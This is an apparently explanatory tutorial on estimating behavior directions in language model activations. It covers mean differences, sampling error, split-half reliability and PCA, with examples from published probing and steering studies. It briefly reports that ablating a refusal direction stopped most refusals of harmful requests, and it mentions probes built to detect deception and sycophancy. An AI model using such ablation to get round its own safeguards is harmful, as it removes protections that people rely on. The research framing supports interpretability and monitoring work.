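# Choosing statistical estimators for behavior directions in language model activations

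## What a behavior direction is and what data it is estimated from

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces its next word, and these numbers partly reflect what the model is about to do. When a chat model is going to refuse a request, its activations differ in a fairly consistent way from those for a request it will answer. A behavior direction is an attempt to capture such a difference as one arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers use these directions to watch for deception or sycophancy (deferring to a user's belief over the accurate answer), and to change what a model does without retraining it. They usually have to estimate a direction from examples, often a few hundred texts that show the behavior and a few hundred that do not, and different estimators give different directions from the same texts.

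### Activations and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines this vector at a given layer as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform each position separately. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. It has d numbers, where d is 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

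A direction in this space is a vector w of length 1, and the dot product w·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Small cosines can be meaningful in high dimensions, because two unrelated directions in d dimensions have a cosine of only around 1/√d in size, or 0.02 when d is 2,304. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* and therefore treat a cosine of 0.12 as weak alignment rather than chance. Several behavior directions span a behavior subspace, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them.

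The architecture gives one reason to expect a behavior to lie along a direction. Every block adds its output to the same stream, and later blocks begin by applying linear maps to that stream, so a fixed vector is a convenient way to represent a property. The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) states as the view that models represent meaningful concepts as approximately linear directions.

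Much of the early evidence concerned truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran simple true and false statements through the LLaMA-2 models and plotted the activations along their top two principal components, the directions of greatest variance. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the true statements separated visibly from the false ones. Adding a truth direction to a model's activations could also make it treat a false statement as true. However, the direction that separated true from false varied with the layer and the kind of statement. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions. The two axes became perpendicular in deeper layers and aligned only in layers after those.

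*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models. Removing this direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

The hypothesis does not imply that every behavior has a usable direction. Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A direction estimated from examples can therefore include parts of other features that occur in the same texts. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable direction for giving in when a user pushes back, and argues that contrast sets of the usual size need an explicit control for overfitting.

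### Detection and steering

A direction used for detection is called a probe. The researcher computes the score w·h on new text and treats a high score as a sign of the behavior. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the behavior scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

Steering adds the same kind of vector to the model's activations during generation, replacing h with h + αw at one or more layers, where α sets the strength. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale each direction so that one unit of strength moves the average activation without the behavior to the average activation with it.

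A direction that works for one use may not work for the other. In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for questions about invented entities and those for questions about real ones. This direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model fabricate more answers and refuse fewer questions.

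Most of these methods date from 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Love" minus "Hate", and adds the result to the model's activations during generation. Earlier work had done similar arithmetic on word vectors. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) typically used 5 to 128 stimuli and took the first principal component of the differences between them. Marks and Tegmark proposed mass-mean probing, which uses the difference between two class averages as a detector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged differences over 290 to 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviors, arguing that hundreds of pairs carry less noise than one. Arditi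 and colleagues (2024) also computed their refusal direction as a difference between averages.

### Contrast pairs, layers and tokens

A contrast pair consists of two matched texts, one that shows the behavior and one that does not. How closely they match varies widely. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio start from 306 true statements and cut the last five words from each, leaving fragments such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Each fragment appears twice as the assistant's reply, once after an instruction that describes the assistant as honest and once after an instruction that describes it as deceptive. They take activations only from the reply tokens, because the instruction contains the label and would make detection trivial. In their sycophancy pairs, a geography professor asserts that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. Their high-stakes pairs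 match much more loosely, with a plea for help with a failing dam paired with a request for ideas about a park.

Panickssery and colleagues use pairs of texts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B. They read the activation at that letter. The activation also depends strongly on the letter itself, and this effect averages out across pairs only if A and B each go with the behavior about equally often.

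Some data sets have no pairs. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from several collections and 128 harmless ones from another, and subtracted one set's average activation from the other's. Unpaired data are easier to gather because nobody has to write a match for each text.

The researcher must also choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest steering effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Sadeghi and Becker chose theirs in advance, at about 0.44 of the model's depth. In a later sweep, that layer's average detection score was within 0.004 of the best layer's in all three of their models. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions, then picked one by its effect on separate validation prompts. Separate prompts matter when there are dozens of candidates, because the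 best of many noisy directions looks better on the data used to select it than it will on new data. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), other researchers choose among such candidates by hand or by a statistic such as the similarity between them.

A text has one activation per token at the chosen layer, but most estimators need a single vector per text. The common choices are the last token's activation and the average over tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the last token's activation can contain information from all earlier tokens, while averaging preserves signals spread across the text but dilutes those confined to a few tokens.

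Neither averaging activations over tokens nor using the last token is consistently better. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging worked better for steering between languages. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), mean differences estimated from separate halves of the topics agreed with each other more when taken from the last token. In one small model, agreement was 0.86 with the last token and 0.72 with averaging for English, and 0.71 and 0.40 for Hausa. The choice between nearby tokens can also affect results. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports about 73% success at steering toward moods with directions from one formatting token, and 99% with directions from another slightly later. Marks and Tegmark used the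 full stop at the end of each statement because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, grouping all statements ending in "China", for example, whether true or false.

### A fixed shift plus noise

Once the layer and token are settled, each contrast pair yields one paired difference, the activation of the text with the behavior minus that of the text without it. A simple statistical model describes the i-th difference as

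Dᵢ = δ + εᵢ,

where δ is a fixed vector and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, independent from pair to pair. The covariance matrix records how much the noise varies along every direction. The vector δ is the average that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give, and dividing it by its length gives the behavior direction. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, study this model with normally distributed noise of equal variance s² in every coordinate, so that Σ = s²I, with I the identity matrix. Their subject is the removal of a shift between two data sources, such as two devices that record the same sleeper, but the algebra is the same.

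To see what pairing contributes, write the two activations of a pair as c + δ/2 + e₁ and c − δ/2 + e₂, where c is whatever the texts share. Subtraction leaves δ + e₁ − e₂. The shared content has gone, however widely it varies from pair to pair. Matching is rarely that exact, and *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives the general rule. Let Σ₁ and Σ₀ be the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the behavior, and let K hold the covariances between the two members of a pair. The noise in the paired differences then has covariance

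Σ = Σ₁ + Σ₀ − K − Kᵀ,

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged. The more closely the two texts vary together, the more the last two terms take away.

If an activation coordinate has variance σ² in both texts of a pair and correlation ρ between them, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the noise variance is a tenth of what it would be for unrelated texts. This reduction comes from writing the texts as matched pairs. Subtracting them one pair at a time doesn't reduce the noise further, because when every pair is complete, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

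Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider the ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector, so ε is zero and one pair would be enough to estimate the direction. In real data, ε also includes variation in the behavior itself, because some sycophantic replies are more sycophantic than others.

Three questions about δ are easy to run together:

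- **What is δ?** The texts decide this. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrast sets often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and any such systematic difference becomes part of δ.
- **How close is the estimate to δ?** Here the trouble is sampling noise, the error that comes from having few examples, and more pairs reduce it.
- **Is one direction enough?** Perfect knowledge of δ would not settle this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds geometrically distinct directions, although steering along them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction can therefore suffice for control while the activations contain more structure.

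### Which estimators use the labels

Estimators also differ in the information they require about the texts, which can include class labels (whether each text shows the behavior) and pairing (which two texts belong together).

| Estimator | What it looks for | Class labels | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | The shift between the two class averages | Yes | Optional |
| Linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression | The direction that best separates the classes | Yes | No |
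| Sliced inverse regression | Directions along which average activations move as a score changes | Yes, and they can be graded | No |
| Principal components of paired differences | Directions of greatest variance among the differences | Only to fix the sign | Yes |
| Principal components of activations | Directions of greatest variance among all activations | No | No |

*Representation Engineering* classes principal component analysis (PCA) as unsupervised, meaning that it works without labels. For paired differences, this slightly overstates the lack of supervision. Someone has already matched the texts so that each pair differs in the behavior but agrees on most other things, which provides a good deal of information even if PCA never receives the label of either text. PCA still lacks information about which text in each pair shows the behavior, so it can recover a line but not which end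 of the line means "deceptive".

Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference before applying PCA to behaviors such as honesty. Standard PCA first subtracts the average, which would be the estimate of δ itself if all the differences pointed from "without" to "with". Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that Marks and Tegmark include in their comparison, similarly finds truth directions from pairs of statements with opposite truth values, but does not need labels for which statement is true.

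### A running example

To see how hard the estimation is, suppose d = 4,096, n = 200 pairs, and δ has length 10. Suppose also that the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate and is uncorrelated between coordinates. The dimension ratio c = d/n is then about 20.5.

The problem would be easy if the right direction were known. Projected onto it, the paired differences have mean 10 and standard deviation 1, so practically every pair falls on the correct side of zero. When the direction is unknown, a single pair gives very little information about it. The noise in one pair has a typical length of √4,096 = 64, compared with 10 for the signal, so the pair's cosine with δ is only about 10/√4,196, or 0.15. Two different pairs have a typical cosine of 0.024 with each other, against a chance level of 0.016. The covariance matrix is even harder to estimate, because it has about 8.4 million distinct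 entries and the 200 differences contain only about 819,000 numbers.

The variance of 1 is a choice of units. The problem depends on the length of δ relative to the noise, so if the paired differences had a noise variance of 0.01, a δ of length 1 would give the same problem. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per dimension, among activations with the same label, of about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model.

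Equal noise in every direction is a simplification, however. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that what a single layer adds to Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream clusters in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions. Variance can be far more concentrated than that. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models need hundreds. In the running example, no direction has more noise than another, so a strong component unrelated to δ can only arise by chance in the sample. In real activations, such a component may be a direction of large variance that is unrelated to the behavior and will remain as the sample grows.

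## Estimating one direction with the mean difference

The 200 pairs of the running example contain too little information to estimate a covariance matrix, but the mean difference does not need one. It estimates only the 4,096 coordinates of δ, each by a plain average. For n complete pairs, the estimator is

D̄ = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)/n,

and dividing D̄ by its length gives the estimated behavior direction. For unpaired data, D̄ is the average activation of the n₁ texts with the behavior minus the average activation of the n₀ texts without it.

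Sometimes a researcher has examples of a behavior but no clear set of opposites. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to subtract the average over the whole data set, including the examples of the behavior, from the average over those examples. If a fraction π of the texts shows the behavior, the result is 1 − π times the difference between the average of those texts and the average of the rest, so it has the same direction but is shorter.

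The noise in a paired average has covariance Σ/n, where Σ excludes the variation shared by the two texts in a pair. The noise in an unpaired average has covariance Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀, which still includes that variation. At the correlation of 0.9 considered earlier, a mean difference from 200 unrelated texts per class would be as noisy as one from 20 matched pairs.

Unpaired estimates are also noisy when one class is small. If 100 texts show the behavior and 100 do not, increasing the second group to 10,000 removes only about half of the noise variance, because the other half comes from the 100 texts that show the behavior.

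### The error law

Write the estimate as D̄ = δ + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of the n noise vectors. The squared length of ε̄ is on average tr(Σ)/n, where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the noise variances of all d coordinates. When the noise covers many dimensions, almost all of ε̄ is perpendicular to δ, because only one of those dimensions runs along δ. The estimate is therefore close to the long side of a right triangle whose other two sides are δ and ε̄, and Pythagoras' theorem gives its squared cosine with the true direction:

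cos²(D̄, δ) ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + tr(Σ)/n).

Dividing through by ‖δ‖² puts this in a form that is easier to use:

cos²(D̄, δ) ≈ n/(n + R), with R = tr(Σ)/‖δ‖².

The ratio R is measured in pairs. With n = R, signal and noise have equal length and the cosine is 0.71. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 4.3R pairs, 0.95 takes 9.3R, and 0.99 takes 49R.

In the running example tr(Σ) is 4,096 and δ has length 10, so R is about 41. Averaging 200 pairs shrinks the noise from a length of 64 to 4.5, and the cosine is 0.91. If δ had length 2 instead, R would be 1,024 and the same 200 pairs would give a cosine of 0.40. Reaching 0.9 would then take about 4,400 pairs.

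| Length of δ | Cosine with 50 pairs | With 200 pairs | With 1,000 pairs | Pairs needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 175 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 700 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 4,400 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 17,500 |

Halving the length of δ quadruples the number of pairs needed, so a subtle behavior can require far more data than an obvious one. When the noise has the same variance s² in every coordinate, tr(Σ)/n equals s²c, where c is the dimension ratio d/n. In general, however, extra dimensions lower the cosine only to the extent that they add noise. Ten thousand additional coordinates with almost no variance would barely change it.

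The law describes an average over samples. In the running example, the cosine would vary by only a few thousandths from one set of 200 pairs to another. Real noise can be spread much less evenly across directions. If a single direction held half of the noise variance, the squared length of ε̄ would have a standard deviation of at least about 70% of its mean, and some samples would give a much better direction than others.

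We can estimate both parts of R from the data. The trace is estimated by the sum of the squared distances of the Dᵢ from D̄, divided by n − 1, and 200 pairs are plenty because the trace is a single number. The squared length of D̄ overestimates ‖δ‖² because it includes the noise, but subtracting the estimated tr(Σ)/n corrects for this.

### Split-half agreement

A more common check needs no formula for the noise. The researcher divides the pairs at random into two halves, computes a mean difference from each, and takes the cosine between them. Each half has n/2 pairs, so its noise has twice the variance. The two noise vectors are independent and, in many dimensions, nearly perpendicular to each other, which leaves δ as the only thing the halves have in common. The expected split-half agreement is

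r ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2tr(Σ)/n) = n/(n + 2R).

In the running example this is 0.71, well below the accuracy of 0.91, because each half uses only 100 pairs and both directions are noisy. Accuracy compares one noisy direction with an exact one.

The Spearman–Brown correction, which dates from 1910 and comes from the study of mental tests, converts r into the reliability of the full sample: 2r/(1 + r). Putting r = n/(n + 2R) into this expression gives n/(n + R), which is the squared cosine from the error law. The accuracy of the full-sample direction is therefore approximately

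cos(D̄, δ) ≈ √(2r/(1 + r)).

An agreement of 0.71 gives 0.91, and an agreement of 0.09, which a δ of length 2 would produce, gives 0.40. Survey researchers use the same two steps. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) splits its respondents into random halves 1,000 times, applies the correction, and takes the square root of the result as the highest correlation expected from a noise-free prediction.

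Noise also lowers the cosine between the estimated directions for two different behaviors. If the estimates come from separate data, the expected cosine is the true cosine multiplied by both accuracies. Two estimates of the same direction, each with an accuracy of 0.7, would have a cosine of about 0.49. For this reason, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between its contrast directions for false negatives and false positives with the split-half agreement of each direction, not with 1.

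### Testing whether there is any shift

The mean difference D̄ has nonzero length even when δ is zero. In the running example, noise alone would give it a length of 4.5. Projecting the same 200 pairs onto that direction would produce an average score of 4.5 with a standard deviation of about 1, so nearly every pair would fall on the correct side of zero. When the noise is equal in all coordinates, this spurious separation is √c standard deviations. It disappears on new pairs, whose average score is zero.

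Separation measured on the fitting data is therefore a poor guide. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which used 16 contrast pairs per concept, reports a separation of 8.37 standard deviations for harmful content in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Resampling the 16 pairs with replacement gave a 95% interval from 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below the reported value.

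The sign-flip test compares the length of D̄ with what noise alone would produce:

1. Compute the length of D̄ from the real paired differences.
2. Multiply each Dᵢ by +1 or −1 at random, average the results and record the length.
3. Repeat the second step 999 times.
4. Count how many of these lengths are at least as great as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

The test relies on symmetry. If the behavior makes no difference to the activations, the order of subtraction within a pair doesn't matter, so Dᵢ is as likely as −Dᵢ. Flipping the signs of whole vectors also preserves the correlations between coordinates, so the test doesn't require an estimate of Σ. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that, for one-dimensional data, the false-positive rate stays at or below its nominal level at any sample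 size if the data are symmetric, and approaches that level in large samples if they are not. *Consistency of invariance-based randomization tests* (2021) proves that, for signal vectors hidden in noise, a version of the test that uses the largest coordinate of the average is certain to detect the signal in the limit once the signal is roughly twice the noise level. With unpaired data, the test shuffles the class labels instead of flipping signs.

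In the running example, the squared length of D̄ is about 120, while the flipped averages have squared lengths near 21. The test can also detect a shift when the data estimate its direction poorly. If δ has length 2, the squared length of D̄ is about 24.5, and the flipped averages have squared lengths around 20.5 with a standard deviation of 0.45. D̄ is then nearly nine standard deviations above the flipped averages in squared length, but its cosine with δ is only 0.40. A small p-value rules out pure noise, but the estimated direction may still be imprecise, and a consistent difference in text length could produce the same p-value as easily as the behavior could.

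### Several pairs on one topic

All of these calculations treat the pairs as independent, but contrast sets often contain several pairs on the same topic, or combine many questions with a few instructions. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) built 200 examples per behavior by combining five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions each. Any quirk of one prompt recurs in 20 examples, and averaging over more questions does not remove it.

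Suppose that every topic has m pairs and that a share ρ of the noise variance is common to all pairs on a topic. The noise in the mean difference is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large in variance as for independent pairs, so n pairs are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take the running example with ρ = 0.2. If the 200 pairs cover 50 topics, they count for 125 pairs and the cosine drops from 0.91 to 0.87. If they cover ten topics, they count for 42 and the cosine drops to 0.71.

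Splitting the pairs so that each of the ten topics appears in both halves hides this loss, because the halves then share the topics' peculiarities as well as δ. Their agreement would be 0.85, and the Spearman–Brown formula would give an accuracy of 0.96 for a direction whose real accuracy is 0.71. Placing five whole topics in each half gives an agreement of 0.34, and the formula then gives the correct 0.71. The sign-flip test should likewise use the same random sign for all pairs on a topic.

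Directions estimated from the same speakers can look more similar than they are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimated emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, and compared directions built from separate halves of the speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from their sharing the same voices. With the voices separated, the anger direction had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other speakers, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. Accounting for groups does not always change the conclusion. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) resampled whole groups of related pairs instead of single pairs, and this did not change whether the interval included zero in any of its 24 comparisons.

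### Reproducibility of a sentiment direction in three languages

Said, Oguntade and colleagues made the most direct measurement of split-half agreement for language models in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. Each contrast pair has a pleased message and an annoyed message about the same subject, and there are 100 pairs on 25 topics in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. They split those fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight (28 and 32 pairs) 100 times, keeping all pairs on a topic in the same group. They tested three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama.

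With activations from the last token, agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, from 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and from 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to these values gives the accuracy of a direction computed from all 60 pairs, which is 0.92 to 0.96 in English and 0.43 to 0.76 in Yoruba. In the error law, R is between 4 and 11 pairs for English and between 45 and 270 for Yoruba. If R is 270, a cosine of 0.9 would require more than 1,100 pairs. That extrapolation is rough, since the 95% interval for the lowest Yoruba agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.30, and Said and colleagues caution that nobody has established that the correction's assumptions hold for these activations.

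The order of the languages is much more stable than the individual agreement values. The researchers re-split the topics into selection and evaluation sets twenty times. English ranked above Hausa, and Hausa above Yoruba, in all 77 complete comparisons, but one model's agreement for Yoruba ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. Three people wrote the texts in each language, each covering different topics, so splitting by topic also mixes in differences between writers.

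Logistic regression probes trained on the 40 selection pairs nevertheless always beat the 50% expected from guessing, with 97 to 100% accuracy on the English evaluation messages and 63 to 74% on the Yoruba ones. Even for the model with a Yoruba agreement of 0.10, the probe classified 63% of the Yoruba messages correctly.

The error law shows how an inaccurate direction can keep enough of the signal to classify well enough for detection. If δ has length 2 and the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.40 with the true one, the scores of new pairs have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. About 79% of pairs then land on the correct side of zero, compared with 98% for the true direction.

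Uneven variance in the activations can further widen the gap between how similar two directions are and how similar their scores are. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) trained preference directions on two separate halves of 941 users and found a cosine of only 0.37 between them. The directions' scores on held-out pairs still correlated at 0.92, and their accuracies differed by 0.002. Two directions can produce nearly the same scores if they agree where the activations vary a lot and disagree where they hardly vary. The ordinary cosine weights every dimension equally, so it counts the disagreement in full.

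Said and colleagues also compared the mean difference with the weight vectors of logistic probes, fitting both to the same halves at the same layers. The mean difference was more reproducible in all 23 eligible combinations of model, language and token choice, and in 17 of them the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. For English in one Gemma model, agreement was 0.88 for the mean difference and 0.68 for the probes. For Hausa in the largest Gemma model, it was 0.61 and 0.15. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the mean difference, because the researchers chose the layers based on the mean difference's agreement and used a single regularization setting for all the probes.

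Their comparisons between native and translated texts show why noise matters when interpreting a cosine. In one model, the Hausa directions from native and machine-translated texts had a cosine of 0.58. Based on the split-half agreements, two noisy estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of 0.82. The interval for the gap excludes zero, so translation probably changed the direction itself. In another model, the Yoruba cosine was only 0.30, but noise alone would be expected to lower the cosine between two estimates of the same direction to 0.26.

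A direction with high agreement may not represent sentiment. One layer of AfroLlama gave a Yoruba agreement of 0.94 on the selection topics before the researchers screened out layers where sentiment overlapped with sentence length. The direction from that layer had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.997 with the direction that separates long messages from short ones.

### Convergence toward a larger sample

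Another way to judge sample size is to measure how quickly the estimate stabilizes as pairs are added. Braun (2025) did this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* for 36 multiple-choice behavior data sets, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, where d is 4,096. For each data set, Braun computed a reference mean difference from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets at each of ten sizes, from 15 to 150 pairs. Braun then took the cosine between each subset's mean difference and the reference. For most data sets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

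The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates these figures. Suppose δ were zero. A subset of 100 pairs would still make up a fifth of the reference average, and the two would have a cosine of

√(100/500) ≈ 0.45

without containing any signal. For 150 pairs the figure is 0.55. The baseline for this experiment is therefore far above the usual chance level of 0.016.

The effect of the overlap depends on the strength of the signal. Under the error law, the expected cosine between subset and reference equals the subset's accuracy divided by the reference's accuracy. A cosine of 0.9 with 100 pairs implies that R is about 31 and that accuracy is 0.87 for the subset and 0.97 for the reference. Braun's conclusion therefore still holds for most of the data sets, and the 250 pairs used in the rest of the thesis would give an accuracy of about 0.94. For a weak behavior, the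 cosine with the reference would be more misleading. If δ had length 2 in the running example, the estimate from 100 pairs would have a cosine of 0.52 with the reference but only 0.30 with the true direction.

Braun found that the mean difference converged faster for data sets whose behaviors were easier to steer. Steering also worked better where the paired differences pointed in more similar directions. These findings are closely related because R determines both how quickly the mean difference converges and the typical cosine between two paired differences, which is about 1/(1 + R).

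The way the texts are written can also make the estimate converge quickly. When the pairs contrasted an instruction to show the behavior with an instruction to avoid it, and included no answer, the estimate from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference on most data sets. Overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.14. These directions steered no better overall than those from the ordinary pairs. Directions for the same behavior from different kinds of prompt had average cosines as low as 0.07. The extra consistency may partly reflect wording that recurs across the pairs. In that case, ten pairs give a precise estimate of δ, but δ includes the effect of the instruction.

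### Sample size and steering

Adding αD̄ to a model's activations adds the signal αδ and the noise αε̄. The noise shrinks as the number of pairs n grows, while the signal stays the same. In the running example, every 10 units of signal come with 20 units of noise when n is 10, and with 4.5 units when n is 200.

This fits what Bas and Novak observed when they varied the number of examples behind their steering vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from small samples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger samples could be used at higher strengths before text quality collapsed. The raw mean difference, however, became shorter as they added examples, which they attribute to regression to the mean. The shortening follows from the error law, since the squared length of D̄ is on average ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ)/n. A long vector from a few examples may therefore be long mainly because it is noisy.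 Their plotted example covers only one persona, a vegan, so the size of the benefit for other behaviors is still unknown.

The benefit of steering can stop growing with more examples well before the direction is precise. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered reasoning models that often failed to finish their answers after pruning, which removes part of a model's weights. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed, steering raised the share of coding problems on which the model finished from 34% to 53–58%. Results were similar whether the direction was estimated from 50 examples per class, 100, or the full set.

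Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared steering methods using 3 to 72 pairs per concept in two Gemma 2 models. They scored outputs from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept expression, relevance and fluency. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the mean difference achieved a relatively large share of its full-data improvement with only a few examples, while several methods that train an intervention needed more data to approach their own full-data improvement.

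The improvement that the mean difference kept was small in absolute terms. With 24 labeled texts per concept, it raised the score by 0.21 in the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.01 for a control that shuffled the labels. In the 2-billion-parameter model the improvement was 0.03, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.04 between training subsets. Yang and colleagues set the steering strength using the full data and kept it fixed, so a direction estimated from a small sample might have done better at a strength chosen for that sample.

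Several methods try to remove the noise that remains after averaging. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) filters the direction through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as sums of a few learned features, and reports more successful steering. Whether filtering helps depends on how much noise the estimate contains. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), the filter is a conceptor, a matrix that shrinks the estimate most along directions in which activations vary little. The conceptor reduced sampling noise when each class had a single sentence. With the largest sentiment samples, the unfiltered mean difference had the lower error in all twenty conditions, because the filter removed more signal than noise.

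## Principal components of paired differences

The mean difference averages the paired differences, so an effect that points one way in half of the pairs and the opposite way in the other half cancels. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same vectors but squares their projections before averaging, so opposite signs do not cancel. With a few hundred pairs, sampling noise also distorts the components, but the two estimators can disagree even with unlimited pairs because they estimate different quantities.

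### What centering removes

PCA of paired differences has four steps:

1. Subtract the activations within each pair to get D₁, …, Dₙ.
2. Subtract the average D̄ from every difference. This step is centering, and some versions skip it.
3. Compute the matrix DᵢDᵢᵀ for each pair, which holds the products of all its coordinates, and average these matrices.
4. Take the eigenvector of the result with the largest eigenvalue. This is the unit vector w for which the average of (w·Dᵢ)² is greatest.

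Under the model Dᵢ = δ + εᵢ, unlimited pairs without centering give the second-moment matrix

E[DDᵀ] = Σ + δδᵀ,

because the cross terms between δ and the noise average to zero. The average squared score along w is then wᵀΣw + (w·δ)², the noise variance in that direction plus the squared shift. Centering subtracts δ from every difference and leaves only the noise, so the matrix becomes Σ. The first component is then the direction in which the pairs disagree most with each other, and the mean difference has no influence on it.

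The software company Eigenvector (2020) explains in a technical note that, without centering, the first component points roughly toward the mean when the mean is large relative to the spread. This is usually a nuisance because most analysts want to study the spread around the mean, but with paired differences the researcher is looking for the mean itself. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, describe centering as a critical step that analysts often ignore or downplay.

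As a two-dimensional example, suppose the noise has variance 1 along the first axis and 25 along the second, so Σ = diag(1, 25), and the behavior shifts only the first coordinate.

| δ | Second-moment matrix | Uncentered PCA | Centered PCA | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | diag(17, 25) | Second axis | Second axis | First axis |
| (6, 0) | diag(37, 25) | First axis | Second axis | First axis |

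With δ = (4, 0), both versions of PCA return a direction perpendicular to δ. With normally distributed noise, a probe along that direction orders half of the pairs correctly, the same as chance. A probe along the first axis orders 99.997% of them correctly, because the shift there is four times the standard deviation of the noise. PCA misses this direction because it compares the size of the shift with the noise along the second axis, and that noise does not affect how well the first axis separates the classes.

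The uncentered version switches to the first axis once δ is longer than √24, or about 4.9. The switch is abrupt only because δ lies exactly along an axis of the noise. With δ = (6, 2), the uncentered component is 36° from the first axis, while δ is 18° from it. The cosine between the two is 0.95, and more pairs would not improve it.

In the running example, the noise is equal in every direction, so uncentered PCA with unlimited pairs would recover δ however short it was. Centered PCA could not, because all 4,096 directions would have the same variance.

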